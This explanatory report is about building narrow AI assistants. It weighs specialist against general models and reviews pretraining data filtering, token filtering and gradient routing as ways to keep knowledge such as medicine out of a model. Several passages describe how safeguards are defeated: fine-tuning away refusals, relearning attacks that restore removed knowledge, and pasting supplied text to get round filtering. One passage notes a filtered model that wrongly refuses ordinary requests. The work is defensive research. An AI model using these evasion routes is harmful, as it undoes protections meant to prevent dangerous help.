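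The real version had 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the combination of all four depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, each from a different random starting point, on equal shares of the four subtasks and the combination. Of these, 27 learned the combination within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combination alone learned it within 2 billion examples. By the calculation in the previous section, this puts their true success rate below about 7%, with 95% confidence. The successful networks also needed far fewer examples of the combination than the networks trained on it alone received, because it made up only a fifth of the mixed data.

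Parity is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions is still right only half the time, since the missing bit can flip the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks learned the four small parities first and computed them in their first layer, so the next layer only had to find the parity of four learned values.

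Networks with a second hidden layer, where they can combine the four values, learned much faster than networks with only one and succeeded more often (27 out of 40 against 19). But mixed data also helped the networks with a single hidden layer, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether the effects are as strong on real tasks. The broad training in their experiment covered only the four skills that make up the combination, so it supports teaching a model the parts of its job but gives no reason to add unrelated material such as Roman history. The shop's records may contain only "approved" or "refused", but the list of supporting skills in its scope suggests which easier exercises to add.

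Some networks of this size succeeded, so the others failed because they didn't learn the task, not because they were too small to do it. A developer might therefore train a broad network first and then cut it down, which Michaud and colleagues went on to try.

### Where narrow data are enough

AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, learned from protein sequences and measured structures, and didn't need data on unrelated subjects such as law or cooking. Michaud and colleagues similarly note that self-driving cars don't need a broad collection of text.

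Both tasks have fixed types of input and output, and developers can compare predictions with something measurable, such as a protein's real shape. Their data also include easy cases. Driving video shows empty straight roads as well as crowded junctions, and short folding patterns recur across thousands of proteins, so a model can learn simple things before hard ones without any outside material. The parity networks trained only on the combination had no easy cases to learn from first.

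Narrow data can also be enough for some language tasks. PubMedBERT, an early biomedical language model, was trained only on biomedical text, and *PRISM-Consult* (2025) notes that on several benchmarks this approach could outperform further training of a general model. Biomedical papers consist largely of ordinary sentences, so a model trained on them learns ordinary language as well as medicine.

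Sorting messages into fixed categories suits small models particularly well. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion weights, fine-tuned on one hospital's data, sorted patients' requests better than both a general model with 7 billion weights and a medical model, HuatuoGPT-II. The medical model had far more knowledge of drugs, but the task required applying the hospital's administrative categories, and only the small model was trained on examples of those. The comparison was therefore uneven, as the paper acknowledges, but a company with its own records would have the same advantage.

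The most detailed case comes from hospital administration. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained the Lang1 models on hospital notes and web text, then fine-tuned them to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days or an insurer would reject a claim. They scored the predictions by AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't, so guessing scores 50%.

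The fine-tuned Lang1 with 1 billion weights scored 3.64 to 6.75 percentage points higher than fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. It also scored 1.66 to 23.66 points higher than models up to 671 times its size that were not fine-tuned for these tasks. Training it took about 30 days on 64 high-end chips and cost roughly $180,000.

Lang1 gained this skill only after fine-tuning on records of patients whose outcomes were known. Before that, it stayed close to or below chance on the five tasks, no matter how much text, including hospital notes, it had been trained on. The result does not show that a model could do without general text, because almost nine-tenths of the corpus came from the web. The comparison also favoured Lang1 somewhat, because the largest general model that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned had 70 billion weights, and they used a method that adjusts only a small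 part of the model. A company with the same records and a newer general model might close the gap.

Lang1 also shows that tasks in the same field can need different amounts of breadth. Fine-tuning on readmissions alone raised its score for predicting deaths in hospital from 56% to 84%, so those two tasks seem to have a lot in common. Predicting insurance denials had little in common with the other tasks. A version fine-tuned only on denials scored 87% on them, against 88% for a version fine-tuned on all five tasks, and did no better than about chance on the other four.

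### Where general models overtake specialists

Four of the Lang1 researchers also worked on a comparison in which general models did better. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested two widely used clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks this time were exam questions and open-ended health conversations.

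*Nature Medicine* published a version with newer models in June 2026. Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of the medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On the health conversations, OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0%, while the two clinical products scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

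According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on answers to the test questions. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three physicians judged each reply without knowing which system wrote it, and the general models still did better. Both companies dispute the result, and OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann, who led the research, stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests.

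Some evidence does favour OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts ranked it first. But independence is a concern here too. Spichak describes a preprint favourable to OpenEvidence in which the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

One doctor's habits suggest how both kinds of result could be partly right. Adam Rodman, a hospital AI director who took no part in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for tricky cases. *PsychiatryBench* found a similar division. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its general model Gemma 3, beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on sequences of linked questions, where the leading general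 models reached about 96%.

The models in these comparisons often differ in more than specialisation. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* notes that its medical and general models also differed in generation and scale of training, so the medical models' lower scores don't show that medical training failed. Comparing a specialist with the model it came from avoids most of this problem. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made this comparison using questions about scientific articles, and found that MedGemma scored about the same as its general parent, Gemma 3. In several other pairs, the general parent did better.

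In finance, specialist models tend to do well against others of their generation and then fall behind. BloombergGPT, released in 2023, was trained on general text and 363 billion tokens (word fragments) of financial text. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) reviews it and later finance models, and finds that they made large gains on simpler tasks, such as judging the tone of a news story, but have not caught up with the best general models on complex reasoning.

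Newer general models can quickly overtake specialist ones. The clearest example is in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tested how well models found errors in financial documents. DianJin-R1-7B, a finance model built on the general model Qwen2.5-7B, beat its parent with an F1 score of 15.81%, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. But Qwen3-8B, a general model of nearly the same size from the next generation, scored 39.99%. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a paper from finance-model developers, acknowledges that specialists often become obsolete soon after newer general models appear. Some specialists do stay ahead, at least for a while. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that its finance model with 32 billion weights averaged 81.28 across a mix of financial and general tests, and that its models had a marked advantage over general ones such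 as Qwen3.

The nearest commercial parallel to the returns assistant is Fin, Intercom's customer service agent. Fortune (2024) reported that Fin resolved 51% of queries on average when it ran on Anthropic's general model Claude. Intercom now uses its own model, Fin Apex 1.0, to write Fin's answers instead of a general model. According to company figures in VentureBeat, Apex resolves 73.1% of customers' issues without human help. On the same measure, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each reach 71.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaches 69.6%. Intercom also says that one large customer's rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight.

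Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these numbers. Even if they are right, most of the improvement since 2024 didn't require a specialized model, because general models doing the same job reach about 71%. Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training* reports that Intercom made Apex by further training an open-weights model it hasn't named, so Apex wasn't trained only on customer service. Its resolution rate doesn't show whether it can still do unrelated tasks, such as writing Python.

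A specialist can be worth having even if it scores lower, because it may be much cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which introduces MedGemma, reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma's 4-billion-weight version and the most expensive general model tested. But small general models are cheap to run too. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the 27-billion-weight MedGemma scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper takes as a sign of efficiency. On the same test, the general model Qwen3-14B scored 15.4% with about half as many weights as MedGemma, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%. A business considering a specialist should therefore compare it with a general model of similar size as well as the best one available.

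### What domain training takes away

Training a model further on one domain can also damage abilities the job needs. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, measured a general model before and after medical training, and again after they had tried to restore what it lost:

| Test | Original model | After medical training | After restoration |
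|---|---|---|---|
| Medical average | 56.48 | 60.96 | 60.95 |
| General average (13 tests) | 59.48 | 49.97 | 55.88 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 84.66 | 48.98 | 71.53 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME25) | 65.00 | 41.67 | 56.25 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 58.42 | 48.75 | 54.84 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 84.67 | 85.77 | 86.11 |

Medical training raised a model's score in medicine by 4.48 points but lowered its score elsewhere by 9.51. Its score for broad knowledge rose slightly, while its score for following instructions fell by more than a third. A returns assistant with the same problem might answer product questions correctly but fail to follow the returns policy in its instructions. Training a different model for role-playing did more harm, lowering its general average from 56.93 to 41.11 and its score on logic puzzles from 79.50 to 31.50.

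These losses don't make the models narrow in any useful sense. Nobody chose what the medical model would lose, and it kept most of its programming ability, which medical tasks didn't require. Domain training doesn't always cause losses this large. MedGemma, for example, scored only slightly lower on general tests than Gemma 3 models of the same size.

Developers often try to restore general ability because work in a domain also requires reasoning, following instructions and writing clearly. They can mix general examples into the domain training, but they must then collect and filter those examples and find, by trial and error, a proportion that protects general ability without weakening the specialisation.

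Liu and colleagues instead repaired the model afterwards, using two frozen models as teachers. A copy of the medical model supervised answers to medical prompts, and the original general model supervised answers to general ones. Training made each token produced by the student, the model being repaired, more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. The method also filtered out unreliable signals, such as those that would make a token less likely even though it was plausible under the teacher's probabilities. It recovered about 62% of the general average the medical model had lost and 84% of what the role-playing model had lost, without reducing the specialist scores by more than a hundredth of a point.

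This kind of repair tends to make a model less narrow. Liu and colleagues wanted to restore general ability as a whole, so mathematics and programming returned along with instruction following. A shop that wanted a narrow assistant would restore only the supporting skills in its scope, and would then have to test whether programming had also returned.

### Many skills or one procedure

Whether such selective repair can work depends on how general models perform tasks, which nobody has settled. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model may have learned a large and varied collection of mechanisms, each suited to particular tasks, in which case a developer should in principle be able to transfer the relevant ones into a specialised model that is just as competent. Or a model may rely mostly on a single general procedure. It could then be difficult to build a narrow system as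 strong as a general one, because the same part of the model would be needed to reason well about both returns and code.

The results so far give some support to each view. Lang1 could learn to predict insurance denials without getting better at anything else, and medical training left broad knowledge intact while instruction following collapsed. At least some abilities can therefore change independently of others. But learning about readmissions made Lang1 much better at predicting deaths, and newer general models have improved in finance and medicine without specialising in either.

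A larger collection of separate skills could also produce that broad improvement, so the improvement doesn't settle the question. Kriuk (2026) takes roughly this position in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, arguing that scale produces only "broader narrow intelligence", but he offers this as an opinion and doesn't test it experimentally. A mixture also seems plausible, in which more separable knowledge of particular subjects builds on shared reading and reasoning abilities.

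The answer affects which kind of limit is realistic for the shop. If skills are separate, a capability limit may be able to reduce the assistant's programming ability without affecting how it handles returns. If one procedure handles all these tasks, removing facts may still prevent some answers, but a customer could paste the missing facts into the chat for the assistant to reason from. The shop would then have to rely more on refusals and restricted access. If both are partly true, capability limits should work better against requests that depend on specialised knowledge, such as a diagnosis, than against requests that depend mainly on reasoning.

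### How a builder can tell

The form of the output is a good first clue to how much breadth a task needs. If the system has to pick from a short list of answers, and the company has thousands of past cases with known outcomes, a small specialized model has a good chance of beating a broader one, as it did in sorting patients' messages and predicting insurance denials. A system probably needs more breadth if it has to write freely, weigh several considerations or handle situations nobody anticipated.

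The builder should also check how varied the requests will be. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often outperformed generalists on the types of medical image they had been trained on but did poorly on rare types. A shop that sells only shoes can expect fewer unfamiliar requests than one that adds new kinds of product every month.

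Past records can show whether the data contain easy cases as well as hard ones. If almost every record is a complicated dispute with only a one-word decision, a model may struggle to learn from them alone. Adding simple returns, or notes that explain each step of a decision, would give it easier material to learn from first.

The shop can resolve much of the remaining uncertainty with a small experiment. It could train a small model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 past returns and test each version on returns left out of training. If accuracy keeps rising, more of the same data will probably help. If accuracy levels off too low, the shop can add exercises in date counting and arithmetic. If accuracy then improves, that suggests the model lacked a few particular skills, which the shop can teach without making the model general. If the exercises don't help but a general model fine-tuned on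 the same returns does well, the task probably requires abilities the shop hasn't identified.

The shop should be cautious about a flat result, because networks learning parity can show almost no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. It should also score simple and multi-step returns separately, since a good average can hide failures on the harder ones.

To find out whether a specialist is worth keeping, the shop should test it against the model it came from and against a current general model. All three should get the same instructions. The general models should also get some fine-tuning on returns, because in the comparison of medical image models, light adaptation often changed which model looked best in practice. The shop should repeat the test when a new generation of general models comes out.

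The returns assistant may need different amounts of breadth for different parts of its job. Approving or refusing an ordinary return from a form resembles predicting an insurance denial, and a small model trained on the shop's records might do it well. Answering a customer who writes three rambling paragraphs about a swollen power bank, a lost receipt and a birthday present is much more likely to need a model trained on a wide range of text.

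## Training a model without out-of-scope knowledge

A shop's returns assistant may need to learn from a wide range of text, but it may not need all of it. The shop wants an assistant that can follow a rambling complaint but can't diagnose a sore shoulder. Whoever pretrains the model could try to keep it from learning medicine by leaving medical text out of the training data. If this works, the shop doesn't have to rely on the assistant refusing medical questions, because it lacks the knowledge to answer them.

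The crudest way to keep medical knowledge out of a model is to remove every document about medicine from its training data. A more precise method removes only the medical words. Developers can also train the model on all the data, steer what it learns about medicine into particular weights, and delete those weights after training.

### Leaving out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested document filtering as a way to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They were worried about models with downloadable weights, because anyone can fine-tune away the refusals. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about viruses and laboratory methods, as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

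The filter had two stages. The first was a text search for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. Documents with fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the training data, passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples could identify which of the remaining documents to drop. It could keep, for example, a notice that mentioned pathogens but only told people to cover their coughs. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

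O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the text search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter used the classifier in the final stage and dropped only 4.96% there. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

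The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple choice, where a model can sometimes guess from the form of the answers (always picking the longest one scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio). O'Brien and colleagues found no loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

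To measure how much training would restore the removed knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which researchers can typically undo within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of unwanted subjects. This second test is relevant to the shop, which would probably fine-tune its model on returns conversations and wouldn't want to restore other abilities by accident.

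A study of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose was less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and almost as well on others, and the effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights. But fine-tuning on sequences from the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and even for the largest models this took only about $80 of computing.

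These results conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and they accept that 300 million tokens is not very much. They expect finding good data to be an attacker's main obstacle, since WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had the data. That assumption is reasonable for most of what a shop would want to remove, because medical articles and Python tutorials are free online. But customers who can only type into a chat window can't fine-tune the model. For the shop, slow relearning is therefore useful mainly as evidence that the knowledge is really missing.

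O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge. Earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text had mixed results. A shop that wants a polite assistant probably can't get one by deleting rude text from its training data.

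### Leaving out words

A document about one subject often contains a little of another. The English web pages used to train GPT-2, an early language model, included occasional snippets of French, and the model learned some basic French from them. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep such snippets or discard the entire page.

Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

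The researchers first needed a classifier that could judge single tokens, but nobody had labelled text that finely. They got labels from Google's Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

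Labelling the whole training set this way would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of labels. It reads text forwards and backwards because the words on either side of "virus", for example, may show whether it means an illness or a computer problem. On web text, the classifier's F1 score was 0.894 out of a possible 1.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering out the tokens flagged as medical. With masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about the words from seeing them in context. Removal also replaces each medical word with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it, but the surrounding text makes less sense.

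The classifier gives each token a probability of being medical, and the developer sets the threshold above which a token is filtered out. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at thresholds that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and did the same with document filtering. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering consistently raised biology loss less than document filtering did. No threshold avoided the trade-off, because filtering more tokens removed medical knowledge more thoroughly but also made the models worse at everything else.

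Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in other subjects.

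The figure of 7,000 measures how little the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach. To measure that difficulty, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared these models with one treated with RMU, a method for unlearning knowledge after pretraining. At 1.8 billion weights, token removal required 13 times as much medical text as RMU, masking 3 times as much, and document filtering only 1.5 times. That last advantage is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues reported over circuit breaking, although the two teams used different models, subjects and measures of recovery. A business should therefore ask for a relearning test on the model it plans to use.

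A model trained without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions. When asked common health questions, the filtered models gave answers that were sometimes repetitive nonsense and sometimes fluent but false. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Such answers could be worse for the shop than a competent diagnosis, so the shop would still need to train the assistant to decline medical questions.

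Removing medical tokens made refusal training easier. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so in a shop it would wrongly refuse many customers. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn when the model only has to separate words it was trained on from words it wasn't.

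Filtering depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a stricter threshold and training a larger model, but this costs more and discards more useful text. *DETER* (2026) trains the model against medical text as well as filtering it out. In a model with 113 million weights, training against medical text made medicine harder to relearn even without a filter, but combining the two preserved general ability better. A filter still matters because ordinary training on medical text counteracts the training against it, and a larger model may have room to learn from both.

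### Steering knowledge into removable weights

With filtering, the model still trains normally on every medical sentence the classifier misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed a method that better tolerates such mistakes. After each batch of examples, training calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to improve the model's predictions. Normally, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these changes, so that the developer decides which examples affect which weights.

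Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this on a small model trained on children's stories, with forests and trees as the unwanted subject. They added extra neurons (small groups of weights) to some of the model's layers, then trained it on all the stories. At selected words in the forest stories, they reduced or reversed the learning in the original parts of those layers, so the extra neurons took in most of what the model learned about forests. They then deleted those neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

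When every forest story was labelled, filtering them out of the training data was the method most resistant to relearning. When some were left unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of the model's knowledge of forest stories than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew as more text was routed.

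Cloud and colleagues describe an effect they call absorption. Once some neurons specialise in forests, they also help predict forest stories that nobody labelled, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn about forests. In a separate experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal signal, and related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too.

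The researchers also tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing what it learned from just 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to chosen neurons. Deleting those neurons also damaged the model's general ability, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training and then retrained it on two virology examples. Its loss on virology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on general text. Retraining on two examples is a very mild test of whether a model can relearn what was removed, and the developers of a commercial product would need a much harder one.

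Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups, and each group changes different weights:

| Training text | What happens during training | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly in the forget domain | The model uses all its weights, but training cancels changes to the general ones | Reserved weights only |
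| Clearly in the retain domain | Training switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them | General weights only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Training proceeds normally | Both |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. If the forget domain is medicine, an article the classifier confidently labels as medical can change only the reserved weights. A medical article in the uncertain group can also change the general weights, but absorption should direct most of its effect to the reserved ones.

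To check this, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, in the uncertain group. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the amount left in that group. That percentage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. With filtering, by comparison, the model learns from all the text the filter misses.

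A more realistic test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. The test compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, selective gradient masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. The model trained with selective gradient masking and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

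Gradient masking was about seven times as resistant as unlearning, but no more resistant than strict filtering. It needed 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. It makes most sense where labels are unreliable, or where a strict filter would remove too much related knowledge. A developer with accurate labels could filter instead and avoid the extra computation.

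These models are tiny by commercial standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could do useful work. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing on larger models, with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Those runs covered only later stages of training, so they don't show that the method can keep a whole subject out of a large model during pretraining.

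### Keeping one domain instead of removing one

In tests of filtering and gradient masking, researchers removed one named subject and kept everything else. A shop that wants a truly narrow assistant would need to do the reverse, and keep only knowledge of returns and the skills that support it. The same tools could do this in principle, since a classifier can look for text to keep as easily as text to remove, but the test results don't show that it would work.

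A filter that removes medical text from the training data leaves in knitting patterns, because nobody listed knitting, while a filter that keeps only text about product returns drops them. The second filter is therefore much better at producing a narrow model, but its mistakes do more harm to the assistant's work. If the first filter misses a medical article, the assistant learns a little medicine, whereas if the second wrongly drops a page about calendars, the assistant may be unable to apply a 30-day limit.

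The shop would also have much less text left to train on. O'Brien and colleagues kept over 90% of their documents. Suppose the shop has 100,000 past conversations of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' corpus was 11,000 times as large. By a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, the shop's conversations would suit a model with 2.5 million weights, which is smaller than any of the language models in these experiments.

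Removing out-of-scope web text from the training data is unlikely to make the assistant more competent. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) found that sufficiently large models can tolerate a lot of irrelevant or junk text and even learn something useful from it. When computing power is plentiful and text is limited, training without any filter may work best. Mohri studied filtering for quality, not safety, but the finding suggests that a developer who discards most of a corpus is giving up competence for narrowness.

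Some research supports training on less text. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) found that pretraining on a small specialised corpus alone could give a model a useful internal representation of text. That may be enough to sort messages, but probably not to write replies.

A more promising plan is to train such an assistant on general text first and then specialise it. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) trained a model on all domains, copied it, and continued training each copy on one domain. The shared stage can teach what every domain needs, such as grammar, and the later stage can teach a field's own vocabulary. The paper argues that a small amount of shared training is sufficient. If so, a developer could give a returns model much less general text than usual. But the experiments were designed to get good performance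 from limited data, so a developer would still have to test how much unrelated knowledge each copy had picked up in the shared stage.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) takes the opposite approach, mixing domain text into general pretraining from an early stage and repeating it 10 to 50 times. In fields whose text is unlike most of the web, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way beat an ordinarily pretrained one with 3 billion. It also lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning. This is good for a company that only wants competence, but the cheapest way to build a strong specialist can also preserve its other abilities, which is a drawback for a company that wants narrowness.

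*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the closest design to keeping only one domain. It uses gradient routing to build a model with a large core, which learns general knowledge, and several smaller modules, which each learn from one labelled set of data. A single training run can approximate five separate models trained on differently filtered data. A supplier could give the shop the core and a retail module, and leave out the modules for medicine and programming. However, the assistant would still have any knowledge the core learned from the general text.

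Current evidence best supports listing specific subjects to exclude. For example, the shop could ask for a model without medical knowledge and accept that it will still know about knitting. It should be more cautious about removing programming knowledge, because the experiments with document filtering, token filtering and selective gradient masking targeted biology, medicine or a language, not programming.

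### What goes with the removed knowledge

Subjects overlap, so removing a model's knowledge of one usually weakens its knowledge of related ones. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The strict filter made it worse still at these subjects because it dropped articles on them too. Selective gradient masking weakened related subjects more than the weak filter did but less than the strict one, and it removed more biology knowledge than either.

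Some of this loss comes from bad labels, and better classifiers can reduce it. The rest may be unavoidable. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, where much of the necessary knowledge is ordinary biology. A narrow filter may leave enough for a model to work out what was removed, while a broad one could make the model useless for biology. They argue that gradient routing could offer a better compromise, but they do not claim that it can remove the conflict.

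The shop has a similar problem with medicine, because its assistant still has to recognise reports of burns. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that it could probably do this after filtering. They could use their filtered models' internal activity to separate medical from non-medical words almost as well as with an unfiltered model. But the filtered models were much less useful for telling branches of medicine apart, such as neurology and infectious disease. An assistant trained this way might recognise that a message is medical but be unable to tell an urgent injury from an old ache. The shop could send all medical messages to staff, or keep basic safety information in the training text.

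### Who can afford it

The shop can't apply any of these methods to a model that someone else has already pretrained. It would have to pretrain its own, which is expensive even for a small model. Pretraining Lang1, the hospital model, cost roughly $180,000. O'Brien and colleagues trained much larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, but these were still weaker than other openly available models of similar size.

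The cost of pretraining a narrow model would also recur, since a specialist model's advantage tends to shrink as general models improve. For this reason *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, recommends fine-tuning the latest general model in most cases. Its advice concerns competence, and a company seeking narrowness wants to avoid a general model's broad knowledge. But a company that pretrained its own narrow model would still have to compete with rivals that followed the advice.

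Filtering is much more affordable for a company that is already pretraining a model, because O'Brien and colleagues' classifier added less than 1% to the computing bill. A large developer could therefore offer a version without medical knowledge to thousands of businesses and spread the cost. It couldn't easily offer every shop a different set of exclusions, because each set would need its own training run unless modular training becomes reliable at commercial scale. A shop will probably have to choose from the versions its suppliers offer.

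### Knowledge supplied at run time

Even a well-filtered model can use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Although filtering had removed the facts, the models could still read, as any useful assistant must.

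Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at answering questions, even when they were given the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness as filtering.

A customer could therefore paste a leaflet about shoulder injuries into the chat and ask which injury they have. The assistant would add less than if it had its own medical knowledge, since the customer already has the leaflet, but it would still be applying the leaflet to a particular person, and the shop might be responsible for the answer. The shop could also cause the problem by connecting the assistant to a web search. Removing medical knowledge during pretraining and then letting the model look it up would waste most of the effort, so the shop has to restrict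 the assistant's sources as well as its training.

It is less clear whether supplied text can restore a skill. A model can find an answer in an abstract just by reading it, but a pasted tutorial may not replace the practice needed to write a working program. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might still learn a removed ability from a few examples in the prompt, and nobody has tested their method on models that capable.

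Companies can also use this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep specialised knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The shop's pharmacist could then use the filtered model with a medicines database, while customers use the same model without one.

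## Cutting a general model down to one task

Most shops can't pretrain a narrow model, but several developers publish the weights of their general models. A shop could start from one that already reads and writes well and cut away what its returns assistant doesn't need, which would usually cost much less than pretraining. The difficult part would be removing what the model has already learnt about medicine and Python without damaging the skills the shop wants to keep.

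*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) set out an early plan for making specialists from general systems. The plan was meant to let people safely use future AI systems that could improve other AI systems. Such a system would first produce the most compact version of itself that could still learn new subjects well (MDL stands for minimum description length). This compression would remove knowledge such as a Chinese dictionary or the facts of biology, which a general learner doesn't need to contain in order to learn it later. Developers would then teach copies of the compressed learner one subject each, controlling all the information that went in. They could also compress each specialist again so that it could no longer learn.

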